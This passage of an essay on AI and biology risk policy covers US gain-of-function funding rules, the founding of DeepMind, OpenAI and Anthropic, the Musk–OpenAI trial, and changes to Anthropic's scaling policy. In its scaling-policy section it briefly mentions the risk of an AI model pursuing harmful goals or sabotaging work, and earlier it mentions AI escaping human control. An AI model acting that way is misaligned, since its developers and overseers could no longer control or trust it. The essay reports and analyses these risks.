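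No known outbreak has come from these experiments, so they have not caused a pandemic, as vaccine researchers may have done in 1977. But they created a virus that, as far as anyone knew, did not yet exist, and each laboratory that keeps such a virus adds some chance of an escape. The experiments would be justified if they prevented more risk than they added, but after more than ten years their supporters have not shown that they do.

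### From a funding pause to a ban

In October 2014, after the CDC's anthrax accident and other lapses, the US government stopped paying for gain-of-function research on flu and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS while it studied the risks. It soon let some coronavirus work resume. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017 and added a review for proposals to make viruses more dangerous, according to *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017).

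The Covid-19 pandemic revived the argument, because American money had supported research on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, the city where the disease was first detected. In June 2025 a WHO expert group said that most available evidence suggested the virus had spread naturally from animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory origin because China had not provided the data it asked for. American intelligence agencies are divided. The CIA came to favour a research-related origin in January 2025, with low confidence. Several widely cited studies point to a market in Wuhan, but other scientists dispute them. Even if the virus came from a laboratory, it might have been collected in the wild and never altered. For now, Covid-19 is not evidence for or against the claim that research meant to prevent pandemics causes them.

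In May 2024 the White House extended special reviews to more experiments, though Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) notes that the new rules were narrower than an earlier proposal many scientists had opposed. They were due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and called for stricter rules. The deadlines passed without those stricter rules, and Reason (2025) reported signs that NIH was still funding risky virus research. NIH had nevertheless paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu. Tuberculosis is unlikely to cause the next pandemic because it spreads slowly and is treatable.

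The new policy finally came on 20 July 2026. The United States Government (2026) now refuses to fund research likely to produce any of seven outcomes if the result could seriously harm society. These include making a microbe spread more easily, helping it evade immunity or drugs, and bringing back an extinct one. The ban also covers mirror organisms. Research that might produce one of these outcomes must go to a single independent review body, and scientists who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

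The old rules mostly applied to listed microbes, whereas the new policy covers any microbe and asks researchers to judge the risk themselves. This brings in dangerous microbes that aren't on the list, but it makes the rules harder to predict. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, said they could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive" (quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gronvall thinks the policy is meant to discourage all infectious disease research. ASM (2026), the American microbiologists' society, warned that shutting down some of this research would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. If that is right, the ban could add to the danger it was meant to reduce.

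The policy's effect depends largely on how officials apply it. Funding agencies were due to issue detailed guidance by mid-November, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, and universities have until January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The 2025 suspensions continue until the agencies' guidance and the review body are in place. In August, NIH proposed a broader biosafety policy to replace the recombinant DNA guidelines that grew out of Asilomar.

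The American government helped pay for the 2011 bird flu experiments, so a ban like this one would probably have stopped them. It would not stop a company from doing the same work with its own money, or a foreign laboratory from doing it without American funding. The ban also allows scientists to design new microbes on a computer, as long as they don't use federal money to make the dangerous ones.

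## Why DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were founded

The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all said that advanced AI might be catastrophic before they set out to build it. Fear was a real motive in each case, but its importance varied. DeepMind's founders acted mainly out of scientific ambition. OpenAI's founders feared what Google would do with AI, and that fear is hard to separate from ordinary rivalry. Anthropic's founders made the most careful safety argument, though most of the evidence about their motives comes from their own later statements.

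### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any intellectual task a person can. Hassabis described the plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else.

Legg thought more about the dangers. In a 2011 interview he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered pathogen. NZEDGE's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist* (2014) also quotes him saying that human extinction will probably happen eventually, though he was talking about the whole of the future. When asked how likely extinction was soon after human-level AI if people built it badly, he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that nobody had a good estimate.

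He wanted to build AGI anyway because he doubted that anyone could make it safe without knowing how it would work. In 2009 he had criticized the Singularity Institute, the research group later renamed MIRI, for betting everything on a single design that it could prove safe. He preferred to fund several promising teams and concentrate on safety once one of them made serious progress. He also said in 2011 that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

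Legg often brought up AGI and its risks with people who wanted to work at DeepMind. He told TIME that he did this to see how comfortable they were with ideas many people found "completely bonkers", so he was testing their open-mindedness more than their caution.

DeepMind found its first major investor, Peter Thiel, through people who worried about AI. Thiel supported the Singularity Institute, and in August 2010 Hassabis spoke at its annual conference, the Singularity Summit. Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation because he wanted a minute with Thiel, according to *DeepMind and Google*, Hal Hodson's profile in the magazine 1843. Legg introduced Hassabis to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, who introduced them both to Thiel (millicosm, in *Book Review*).

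Safety does not seem to have won Thiel over. Hassabis talked to him about why the bishop and the knight in chess are worth the same but have different strengths. Business Insider reports that Thiel later invested about $2.25 million. According to a review of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, Thiel liked the company partly because so few people believed in AGI, and he had stopped investing by late 2012 because it had become too expensive and too mainstream.

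Fear had more influence on DeepMind's sale to Google in January 2014, for about $500 million. Hassabis was not eager to sell but disliked raising money. The founders got Google to agree to a safety and ethics review board. 9to5Google, summarizing Hodson's profile, describes a separate contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, under which an ethics board would control any AGI DeepMind created.

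These were unusual terms for a start-up to demand, and they are the best evidence that the founders' concern was sincere. However, they did not give DeepMind lasting independence. The review board reportedly met only once, in 2015, and in 2021 Google ended years of talks about giving DeepMind more autonomy. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, turntrout, a researcher who resigned, accuses the company of breaking a founding promise by selling AI to the military without restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

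### OpenAI

By 2015 DeepMind's success had become a reason to start a competitor. Sam Altman was then running Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups. On 25 May he emailed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, who had invested in DeepMind and distrusted Google's control of it. Altman wrote that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first".

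Sam Altman suggested to Elon Musk a "Manhattan Project for AI" with about 50 of the best researchers. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the staff would be paid like start-up employees if it worked. Two hours later Musk replied, "Probably worth a conversation". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the exchange from court exhibits.

Altman considered a world without AI but dismissed it in one sentence, whereas the British officers who planned a railway towards Persia in 1903 had forgotten the case in which neither side built one. He did not discuss whether a new competitor would make Google hurry, or whether people who could not stop AI might still slow it down. He promised to support regulation, but in June he suggested waiting to release a planned letter on the subject until the new laboratory was under way.

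Safety was part of OpenAI's plan from the start. In the messages collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman called it "a first-class requirement". In November he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity, and he wanted to mention this veto in the researchers' contracts. Musk's reply dealt only with the corporate structure.

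The founders feared both that AI might escape human control and that one company or person might control it. Sharing research widely may reduce the second danger but increase the first. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that giving AI away could make the world less safe. Ilya Sutskever, who had left Google to lead OpenAI's research, replied that the company should become less open as it got closer to AGI. He thought sharing everything was right for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment.

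The mission helped with recruitment too. In December 2015 Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's staff. He told Musk that the staff were in high spirits and saying that DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. OpenAI also raised each founding employee's salary by $100,000. Musk, who eventually gave $38 million, insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million so that the laboratory would not look hopeless next to Google and Facebook.

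In February 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought its chance of creating AGI would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years, and argued that it was far better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them. American planners took a similar approach to Soviet missiles in the late 1950s.

### Money and control

In 2017 OpenAI's founders concluded that AGI would take far more computing power than they had expected. In July Sutskever wrote that with enough funding they had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". He thought the hardware might cost less than $10 billion. Donations fell far short of that, so the founders discussed starting a for-profit company.

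According to OpenAI (2024), Musk demanded a majority of the shares, full control and the job of chief executive. The company published this account while Musk was suing it and chose which emails to include. But an email that Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, sent Musk and Altman on 20 September 2017 supports the claim about control. They wrote that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's worry that Hassabis might create one, but objected that the proposed structure would let Musk become a dictator himself.

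In September 2017, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman sent Elon Musk and Sam Altman an email that criticized both men as well as themselves. They asked Altman whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it fitted with his political goals. They also admitted that they had let the prospect of financial returns in two or three years drive their decisions. Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

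Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. That April, OpenAI published a charter that warned of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI pledged to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to AGI first. The pledge would typically apply once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The charter also said that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge to have any influence, because safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

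OpenAI's promise to step aside for a safety-conscious rival that was close to building AGI was a serious attempt to deal with the danger of a race, and the closest thing in any of the foundings to a plan for ending one. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival met those conditions. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), the newer set published in April, omits the promise and says only that OpenAI expects to work with governments and other AGI projects at times to solve serious safety problems before going further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, takes this to mean that OpenAI will no longer step aside. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company has also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement. These changes show how little a company is bound by its own promises, but they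 don't show that the founders were insincere in 2015 or 2018.

### The 2026 trial

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, accusing them of turning a charity into a business, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. He told the jury that AI "could kill us all" and traced OpenAI's origin to being called a "specieist" by Google co-founder Larry Page (Fortune (2026)), apparently for putting humans ahead of machines. Musk also argued that AI would be safe only if the people controlling it were not trying to make money from it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

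Musk's own record weakens that argument. In September 2017 he registered a for-profit corporation as a possible new form for OpenAI, and he now develops AI inside SpaceX, a for-profit company. Altman also had a stake in his version of events. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, he said that becoming a for-profit was the only way to raise enough money for safe and powerful AI. He also said the founders had never wanted one person to control AGI, however good that person's intentions. The 2015 emails are better evidence than either man's testimony, because the two men wrote them in private, long before the lawsuit.

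Joshua Achiam, a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2017, testified about the staff meeting where Musk announced he was leaving. Musk said he was unhappy that OpenAI had not overtaken DeepMind and wanted to move faster on his own. Several people who worked on safety asked what would happen if he started a race. Achiam told him that racing to AGI was an "unsafe proposition", and Musk called him a jackass. Achiam's colleagues later gave him a trophy with a golden jackass, inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety."

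Local News Matters reports that Achiam, now OpenAI's chief futurist, admitted under cross-examination that he held more than $10 million in its shares. He therefore had reason to make Musk look reckless, but 50 or 60 people attended the meeting, and the charter published that spring described the same danger. OpenAI's staff understood by 2018 that racing could be unsafe.

On 18 May 2026 the jury rejected Musk's claims because he had filed them too late, without ruling on OpenAI's founding purpose or whether the company had betrayed it (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The jury's verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk's lawyer said there were strong grounds for an appeal.

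Even a ruling on the merits might have revealed little about the founders' motives, since the legal question was whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust. The trial did show that those motives were mixed. Brockman testified that the mission came first for him, but he had written in his journal about how to make a billion dollars (Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*). His stake in OpenAI is now worth about $30 billion.

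### Anthropic and later companies

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela, its vice-president of safety and policy, left the company with several colleagues around the end of 2020. They announced Anthropic in May 2021 with $124 million in funding led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had invested early in DeepMind and gives heavily to work on AI risk.

In a 2023 interview with Fortune, Dario Amodei said that the group who left OpenAI to found Anthropic had believed that models would keep improving with more computing power, but that computing power alone would not give them good values. In 2024 he denied that they had left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. He said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and carry out your own.

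*Core Views on AI Safety*, a 2023 essay by Anthropic, explains why the company builds powerful models. Anthropic argues that some dangers may appear only in models close to human ability, so researchers who work on much weaker ones could miss them. It acknowledges that safety research on such powerful models might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but warns that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers far behind. Amodei also hopes for a "race to the top", in which a leading company adopts good practices and its rivals feel pressure to copy them.

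Ambition and money also mattered in Anthropic's founding. Several of the founders had helped create GPT-3, OpenAI's most powerful model at the time, and wanted to continue that work. In April 2023 TechCrunch reported on a fundraising document in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. This argument for investing quickly would appeal even to people who cared nothing about safety.

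Far fewer of Anthropic's early private papers are public than of OpenAI's, so outsiders cannot compare its founders' explanations with what they wrote to each other at the time. Their willingness to leave a leading laboratory makes the safety motive credible, but does not show how much of the dispute was about safety rather than who should be in charge.

Later founders gave similar reasons. When Musk introduced xAI in 2023, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but he thought that was unrealistic, so he would try to build it well. Sutskever left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The company planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, to keep commercial pressure from interfering, but it also intended to advance AI's abilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

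### The argument the founders share

DeepMind's founders had no serious competitor in 2010, so this argument fits OpenAI and the later companies better. The argument depends on three premises, and each has to be true in a fairly strong form.

| Premise | What it has to mean | What people can check |
|---|---|---|
| It will be built anyway | Others would build it almost as soon without us | Rivals' spending, staff and results, but not when they would have finished |
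| We are safer than they are | Our extra care will last and will make a difference | Safety tests, accidents and broken promises, but not how a company will behave when it is close to AGI |
| Being first gives influence | Leaders can do research, set norms or shape AGI in ways that followers cannot | Whether research needs the newest models and whether rivals copy good practices, but not whether the first AGI will determine the future |

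The first premise is almost certainly true if it means that somebody would build AGI eventually, but that gives nobody a reason to hurry. To justify hurrying, OpenAI's founders had to believe that Google was close, and they judged this badly. Nobody had built AGI by 2019, although Musk had put the chance at only somewhat above 10 percent. In December 2018 he wrote that "humanity's future is in the hands of Demis", in an exhibit listed by Tech Emails. At about that time DeepMind was underestimating how much models would improve with size, and it fell behind OpenAI for a while. Unlike the American bomb project, OpenAI had a real rival, since DeepMind was trying to build AGI, but DeepMind was less far ahead than Musk feared.

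The second premise cannot be true of every company, because at most one can be the safest. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, Anthropic's wanted a different approach from OpenAI's, and Musk and Sutskever both left OpenAI and later started competitors. The biologists at Asilomar noticed that their colleagues thought their own experiments were safe but worried about other people's, and AI founders have much more money at stake than the biologists did. Outsiders can compare the companies' safeguards now, but they had almost nothing to compare when each company started.

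The third premise combines several claims. Researchers can test whether they need the newest models by checking whether findings from weaker models still hold in stronger ones. Whether the first company to build AGI will determine what follows is much harder to test in advance. OpenAI's head start has not protected it from competition so far. In spring 2026, investors valued it at $852 billion and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded more than five years after OpenAI, at about $800 billion.

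Even if all three premises are true, starting another company may still make things worse. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if the existing leader builds AGI first and 10 percent if a more careful newcomer does. If the newcomer has a one-in-three chance of finishing first, its entry lowers the overall risk from 20 percent to about 16.7 percent. But the extra competition may make everyone hurry. If hurrying adds more than about 3.3 percentage points to the risk no matter who wins, the newcomer's entry raises the overall risk.

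## Whether the safety-minded labs intensified the race

OpenAI almost certainly intensified the race to build advanced AI. After it released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google rushed out a competitor and investors put billions of dollars into the field. Anthropic's effect is harder to establish. In 2022 it held back a chatbot because it feared starting a race, but it has since become one of the leaders. Its defenders say it has made its rivals more careful, and the safety policy it published in 2023 is the best test of that claim.

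### Bigger models

OpenAI's GPT models learn by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text. In January 2020, OpenAI researchers including Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei reported that a model's prediction error fell smoothly as its size, training data and computing power increased. They called these relationships scaling laws. Ten times as much computing power cut the error by about 11 percent. The gain was small but dependable, so a company could work out in advance how much its spending would improve a model.

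That May, OpenAI published GPT-3, which was more than 100 times the size of GPT-2. Several of the people who led this work later founded Anthropic. They have since said they scaled the models up partly because smaller ones weren't capable enough for the safety methods they wanted to try.

All this is well documented. The uncertain part is how soon somebody else would have done the same. One rough guide is the number of parameters, the values that a model adjusts during training, in some of the largest models of the time:

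| Date | Model | Developer | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1.5 billion |
| October 2019 | T5 | Google | 11 billion |
| February 2020 | Turing-NLG | Microsoft | 17 billion |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion |
| April 2021 | PanGu-α | Huawei | 200 billion |
| April 2022 | PaLM | Google | 540 billion |

In the year after GPT-2, other companies built models about eleven times as large. At that pace, one of them would have reached the size of GPT-3 in early 2021, about eight months after OpenAI did. The gap could have been longer, because these companies were partly following GPT-2 and few believed that size alone would produce new abilities. OpenAI also showed every rival what to spend money on when it published "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", which makes the paper an information hazard as well as a scientific result.

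### Claude and ChatGPT in 2022

Anthropic finished training its first version of Claude in the summer of 2022, when it had about 50 employees. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile in TIME, reports that Amodei decided to keep testing the chatbot internally because he worried about the consequences of releasing it and did not want to trigger a race. The decision probably cost the company billions of dollars. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," Amodei told Perrigo, but added that it was "not totally clear-cut".

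OpenAI was then preparing to release GPT-4 in early 2023, along with some chatbots. In mid-November its managers told employees to release a chatbot built on an older model within about two weeks. Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times the following February that some executives feared rivals would upstage them by releasing chatbots before GPT-4 was ready. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and by a common estimate it had 100 million users two months later.

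Roose relied on unnamed people who knew the company, so the fear of being upstaged is reported but not proven. Identifying the feared rival as Anthropic is a further guess. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel made it more believable when they wrote in The Atlantic in 2023 that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot had spread inside OpenAI in autumn 2022. But Google had a chatbot too, and Meta had released one that August. Nobody involved in the decision has publicly said that Claude was the reason.

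Even if the guess is right, Claude brought the public arrival of such chatbots forward by only a few months. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, so without the rush its chatbot would probably have reached the public about three and a half months later than it did. Releasing Claude in the summer of 2022 might have started the race about three months earlier, so Anthropic may have delayed the race by withholding Claude about as much as it hastened the race by building it.

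Google's reaction is much better documented. In December 2022 The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had moved teams onto AI products. Google had demonstrated a capable chatbot called LaMDA in 2021 but had not opened it to the general public, partly because false answers could damage the company's reputation. It announced a public version, Bard, on 6 February 2023, and in April it merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory.

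Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI that January, reportedly worth $10 billion, and put OpenAI's technology into its search engine two weeks later. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". Anthropic, which had tried not to start the race, also benefited from the excitement. By mid-2024 it had raised more than $7 billion from investors including Google and Amazon, which left it well funded to compete. Some of this money would have come without ChatGPT, since GPT-4 would have impressed investors a few months later.

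### The case that they sped AI up

In July 2026 Elon Musk said that founding OpenAI had unintentionally accelerated AI. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he also proposed that month that rival companies review each other's most advanced models before release, with the government stepping in only as a last resort. His admission is somewhat credible because it reflects badly on his own decision. But he had lost his lawsuit against OpenAI two months earlier and runs a competitor, so he has reasons to describe the company as a mistake. He also has no special knowledge of what Google would have done without OpenAI.

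He is still probably right. DeepMind underestimated how much models would improve with size, and Google was reluctant to release the chatbot it had. Without OpenAI, the large models and the rush to sell them would probably have come later. A delay of a year or two seems plausible, though this is a guess.

Remmelt Ellen, who helps run a training programme called AI Safety Camp, extended the charge to Anthropic in a 2025 essay. Ellen calls the company's leading researchers "moderate accelerationists". They scaled up GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, then founded a competitor and scaled up models there too. People who feared AI helped them with money and recruits because they promised to put safety first.

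This argument is persuasive for the years at OpenAI, where the same few people did much of the work. It is less clear for Anthropic, because the founders took their skills away from OpenAI when they left. If nothing else had changed, two half-strength teams might have moved no faster than one strong team. Anthropic sped up AI only to the extent that it attracted additional money and talent or made its rivals hurry.

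One forum user guessed in 2023 that the total speed-up from Anthropic's existence was three to five months. That estimate is now out of date. Anthropic was then a small company behind OpenAI, but since releasing Claude 3 in March 2024 it has at times had the most capable public model by some measures, and it now has more than 5,000 employees.

Shaya Zarkesh, who led an infrastructure team at Anthropic and left in about August 2026, describes how its aims changed. At first the company was unsure whether to work on making models more capable at all, then it tried to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward, and eventually it came to see progress towards AI that builds better AI as desirable. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, argues that Anthropic has significantly accelerated the race in three ways:

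- It has advanced the frontier itself.
- It has helped Chinese companies, which train their own models on the answers that Claude gives.
- It has put pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves itself.

Zarkesh also thinks Anthropic's distrust of its competitors and of China has made cooperation harder. A company that races because it distrusts its rivals has a reason to keep distrusting them, because otherwise it would have to question its own work. Zarkesh saw this from inside Anthropic, but joined only in October 2024 and does not estimate how much time was lost. Other former allies have been harsher. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed".

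In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei admits that his "race to the top" on safety works better for a company that is ahead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". A footnote adds that it still works to some extent for a company that is behind. This weakens his case for leading, since a company in second place could keep some of its good influence while accelerating the others less.

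### The case that they did little harm

Large language models were coming even without the safety-minded labs. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design that all the GPT models use, in 2017, and by early 2020 Microsoft and Google were building ever larger models. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone sped up the research by many years. It is a weaker defence of releasing ChatGPT, because Google could have released a chatbot earlier and chose not to.

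A second defence is that early scaling made progress smoother. Sam Altman argued in a February 2023 essay that advanced AI would be safer if it came soon and developed gradually than if it came later and all at once. He thought an earlier start would leave a smaller "compute overhang", meaning computing power that companies could use for training but have not yet.

Suppose, for illustration, that companies could afford to spend $10 billion on a single model six years from now. If they start at $10 million and spend ten times as much every two years, people will see two generations of models in between and can learn from their failures. If every company stays at $10 million for six years and then discovers that larger models work better, one of them may increase its spending a thousandfold in one step. Scaling early brings capable AI sooner but avoids the sudden jump.

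This argument fits GPT-3 fairly well. Training it probably cost several million dollars, when Google's parent company was taking in more than $180 billion a year, so a great deal of money and computing power was unused. The argument fits the years after ChatGPT much less well, because by then the companies were paying for new chips and data centres, which increased the computing power available as well as the amount in use. In early 2024 Altman himself was reportedly trying to raise trillions of dollars to make more chips.

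The jump might also be less sudden than this argument implies. A company that went from spending $10 million to $10 billion would still need time to build data centres, find electricity and learn to train such a large model. A delay would have given safety researchers more years to work, although on weaker models. Nobody has measured these effects against each other.

The last defence is that the safety-minded companies did useful work that others would not have done. In 2024, for example, Anthropic's researchers found millions of patterns inside a version of Claude that correspond to particular concepts, and changed the model's behaviour by turning these patterns on and off. Zarkesh, though a critic, praises the company's research, openness and work with politicians. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long critique on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026) accepts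 that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

Amodei writes that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. His account is plausible because these companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers, but Amodei also has the most to gain from people believing it.

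### A promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Like the Asilomar rules, it called for stronger precautions as the danger grew. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to protect it better against misuse and theft. The company promised to pause development and release if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time.

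The promise had an exception from the beginning. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, explains that the first version let Anthropic loosen its limits only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Many people still thought the promise was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

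On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise to pause from version 3.0 of the policy. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons:

- It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which was not enough to prove that they were dangerous.
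- The American government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.
- One company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. The research institute RAND had described a level of security meant to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

The main argument, which Anthropic sets out in the policy, is that the danger depends on what all the companies do. If a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. Williams and Freund add that the old rules gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could be very expensive.

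The timing left the change open to criticism. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had written on its policy page that it was becoming harder to rule out that its newest model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Under the old rules, crossing it would have obliged the company to show how it had dealt with the risk that a model might pursue harmful goals. Version 3.0 dropped that obligation and replaced the threshold with a higher one. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, so it had already done some of the work the old rules would have required.

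Version 3.0 kept Anthropic's existing safeguards. It also introduced regular reports on the risks of the company's models, including some used only internally, and a public list of safety goals that the company does not promise to meet. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came round to it, because they think a company should be honest about what it will do rather than make a promise it would break. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing more in return. Zarkesh cites the removed promise as a case of safety giving way to competition.

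Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. An appendix sets out what the company still promises to do in response to its competitors. The first two promises concern "highly capable" models, which could replace or dramatically speed up large teams of top researchers in fields such as AI or weapons development.

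| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will very soon have such a model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make that argument | To delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
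| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could add at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises requires a delay when several companies are close together and at least one is careless. A race is most dangerous under those conditions, and Anthropic may well face them. CA23 predicts that Anthropic's lead will be less than a month. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but it alone would decide whether to do so.

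### What the policy changed elsewhere

Anthropic at least helped get other companies to write similar policies. OpenAI published one in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. Governments were also pressing for such policies. Britain asked the leading companies to publish theirs before its summit in November 2023, and 16 companies promised to write safety frameworks at a meeting in Seoul in May 2024. Some companies would probably have written policies without Anthropic's example, though perhaps less detailed ones.

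These policies also influenced California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for AI, which call for developers of the most advanced models to explain, publicly or to regulators, how they manage catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund, who don't work for Anthropic, agree with the company that its policies had this influence. This is an achievement, because laws bind even rivals that would ignore Anthropic's example. However, California's law largely lets companies set their own danger thresholds, so it would not have preserved Anthropic's promise to pause.

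Companies may have copied the exceptions as well. In April 2025, six months after Anthropic widened its own exception, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI had its own reasons to want such a clause, so it may not have been imitating Anthropic, but both companies had now reserved the right to loosen their requirements in response to a less careful competitor.

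Anthropic therefore had considerable influence over what companies disclose, but much less over whether they would stop. Disclosure is a fairly small burden, while a company that stops could lose its place in the race. Williams and Freund argue that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should press harder for regulation, since only governments can make everyone stop together.

### The pace in late 2026

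In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that companies must slow down how quickly they improve their models. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well the model follows people's intentions and values). He also proposed a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

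This pause is a more serious sacrifice than a promise about the future, and Anthropic's policy did not require it. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent that morning, but this is weak evidence that investors don't punish caution. Six weeks is a short delay, and weekend rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in codebreaking may have given investors another reason to buy. It matters more whether competitors will slow down too. Zarkesh sees a hopeful sign in OpenAI's decision to publish figures on how well its models predict text, which companies could use to agree on a common speed, but also notes that OpenAI may expect to do well on that measure.

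METR, a research organization that tests AI models, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes 50% of the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, METR reports that time horizons, mostly on software tasks, are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. In March 2025, when the horizon was about an hour, METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months over the previous six years, or grown a little more than threefold a year. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks.

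METR's figures show that AI is improving very fast and that the pace has picked up, but not who is responsible. Anthropic's growth, larger data centres, better training methods and AI's help with research all happened over the same years, and each encouraged the others. Researchers also cannot compare companies that faced competition from Anthropic with companies that did not, because every leading company faced it.

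Better evidence would have to come from inside the rival companies. Leaked accounts from 2022 describe Google's managers moving people onto new projects because of ChatGPT. Similar records of OpenAI or Google bringing forward a training run because of a new version of Claude would show that Anthropic had hurried its rivals, and might show by how many weeks.

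## Safety research that also makes AI more useful

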